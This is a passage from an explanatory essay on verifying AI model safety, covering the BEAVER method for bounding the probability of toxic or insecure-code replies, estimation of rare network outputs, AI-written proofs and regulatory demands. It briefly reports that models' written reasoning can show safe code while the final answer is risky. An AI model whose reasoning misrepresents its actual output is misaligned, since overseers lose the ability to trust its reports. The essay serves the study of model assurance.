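- BEAVER continues from "Sorry", the likeliest beginning. The reply ends there with a probability of 90%, so 63% of all replies are now known to satisfy the rule.
- It then continues from "The". The address follows with a probability of 60%, so 12% of all replies are known to break the rule.

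After three runs, the probability of an acceptable reply lies between 63% and 88%. The 25-point gap is the probability of replies whose beginnings BEAVER has not finished exploring, and the upper bound counts them all as acceptable. The bounds are valid at every step, so one can stop at any time.

BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished beginning, and Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order is faster. They count a search as complete once no unfinished beginning has a probability above some tolerance ε, so any method must extend every beginning above ε. Adding tokens never raises the probability of a text, so BEAVER extends all of these beginnings before any others.

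This also limits the number of runs needed. A reply has only one beginning of each length, so fewer than 1,000 beginnings of any given length can have a probability above 0.001. For replies of up to 32 tokens, 32,000 runs are therefore always enough.

An earlier, less efficient tool, described in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), kept only the most likely tokens at each step, built every combination of them and passed the result to a general-purpose model checker. It took more than 13 hours to answer one question about five tokens of output from Mistral-7B, and the answer was exact only for the tokens it had kept.

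Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, combining ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counts as risky if more than 10% of replies break the rule, and as safe if 10% or fewer do. The table shows how many of 300 prompts BEAVER settled as risky and how many as safe for two of the tasks.

| Model | Toxicity: risky | Safe | Open | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Open |
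|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 155 | 25 | 120 |

Verifying one prompt took about two minutes. The comparison method draws random replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives sound bounds. For toxicity in Gemma, it settled 52 prompts, while BEAVER settled 282. Across all five models, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxicity with less than a quarter of the computation. For insecure code, it found only 1.2 times as many.

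BEAVER can also show when a model's reasoning is a poor guide to its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues used it on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the reasoning contained a safe draft of the code, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

These proofs are about trained models with SwiGLU or GELU, softmax and RMSNorm, and they cover models hundreds of times larger than VGG16. But each proof concerns a single prompt. Randomly sampling prompts can extend the proofs to a statistical claim, for example that, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial privacy prompts were risky for each model. The proofs for insecure code also assume that once a reply matches one of the checker's patterns, later text can't undo the match.

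BEAVER is much better at proving that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A safe verdict allows one bad reply in ten, which is far too many when the errors could be catastrophic. To prove that the rate is below one in a million, the search would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability unexplored. On toxicity, it left an average of 22–39% unexplored.

Longer replies make this worse. Even if the most likely token at every step had a probability of 90%, the probability of any reply of 66 tokens or more would fall below the tolerance of 0.001. BEAVER could then prove something about such replies only if they broke the rule early. Wadhwa and colleagues name longer replies as the next problem to solve.

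### Estimating without a proof

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, looks for rare failures using estimates instead of proofs. Gross and colleagues had suggested estimating typical errors when worst-case bounds on a small transformer became too loose. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of linear layers and activation functions.

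The obvious way to find an average is to run the network on many random inputs. Wu and colleagues calculate it from the weights instead. The three-neuron function from the earlier examples shows how this works for one layer. If x follows a standard normal distribution with density φ, then for any constant a

mean of ReLU(x + a) = a·Φ(a) + φ(a)

mean of GELU(x + a) = a·Φ(a/√2) + φ(a/√2)/√2

Adding the terms for a = 1 and a = −1 and subtracting twice the term for a = 0 gives an average output of 0.369 with ReLU and 0.396 with GELU, without running the network. GELU's curve causes no difficulty because the average can be computed without dividing the function into straight pieces.

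With more layers, the algorithm has to describe the distribution of values at each layer using cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the means and covariances. Higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. A linear layer changes the cumulants by a simple exact rule. For an activation function, the algorithm approximates the new cumulants from the first few terms of the function's polynomial expansion. This works well in wide networks with random weights because each neuron adds up many nearly unrelated values, and such sums are close to normal.

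For random ReLU networks with two hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. GELU and tanh gave similar results. The theorems cover polynomial activations and show that the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width if the depth is fixed and the required error is small enough.

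The method is most useful for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around two in a million, the typical error was under 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples would produce such an event in only about one in a hundred attempts. BEAVER can't estimate probabilities this low either, because they are too small compared with the probability it leaves unexplored.

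Wu and colleagues hope to train models directly on such estimates, so that a model learns to avoid a disaster that never occurred during training. In their first attempt, they trained a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The networks studied are still very far from language models. They have random weights, no attention and no normalization, and their inputs are normally distributed. Training creates relationships between the weights, so a neuron's inputs are no longer nearly unrelated. Wu and colleagues propose treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but leave this for later work. The estimates also aren't certificates. The theorem bounds the average error over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be badly wrong. Handling weights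 chosen to mislead the method is an open problem.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about networks have so far taken a lot of expert work, but AI is greatly reducing the work needed. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that proofs suit language models especially well because nobody has to trust the model. If it writes an invalid proof, a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects the proof, and the model tries again.

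AI models have quickly become better at writing machine-checked proofs. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reports that in late 2025, general-purpose models could write a program together with a proof of its correctness for 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, three languages for writing verified programs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to check a theorem whose original proof ran to 129 pages.

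A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from existing tests that feed random data into 123 open-source libraries and check for crashes. Claude proved that no crash is possible. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 starting points and inputs under 64 MB, and they apply to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs fill about 180 million lines. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

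None of these proofs is about a neural network's weights, and software is easier to verify for two reasons. First, "the program doesn't crash" is a clear specification that applies to every library. Second, programmers can usually explain why they wrote their code the way they did, and a proof can follow that explanation, whereas training produces weights without one.

AI could still reduce some of the work of verifying networks. People had to devise the argument behind every compact proof. Gross and Agrawal, who led that work, also co-wrote the Anthropic study, so they may explore the connection. AI could also prove that a verifier's code is correct, which would help with the wrong verdicts that verifiers still give in competitions. *Spec2Weights* (2026) starts from a specification instead of an existing network, has a language model write a network from it, and certifies the result.

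Producing arguments with less effort, however, doesn't shorten the long calculation in a compact proof or make an NP-hard problem easy. If a model behaves well only because thousands of small errors happen to cancel, there may be no short proof. AI also can't prove that a model has a property it lacks, and BEAVER's results suggest that current models lack many desirable properties.

### What laws and companies ask for

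Whether assurance needs proofs depends partly on what regulators demand, and they don't currently demand mathematical proofs about models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

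The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by the end of 2025 name dangerous capabilities, set out tests for them, and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. None requires formal verification before release.

In this legal sense, a developer can assure a frontier model without any of the guarantees in the argument. Testing still isn't an adequate substitute for them, because it covers only the cases someone tries. Under the same limit on computation, BEAVER found many risky prompts that sampling had left undecided. The AI Act refers to the state of the art, so if bounds like BEAVER's became routine, a regulator could reasonably expect them for the narrow properties they can express.
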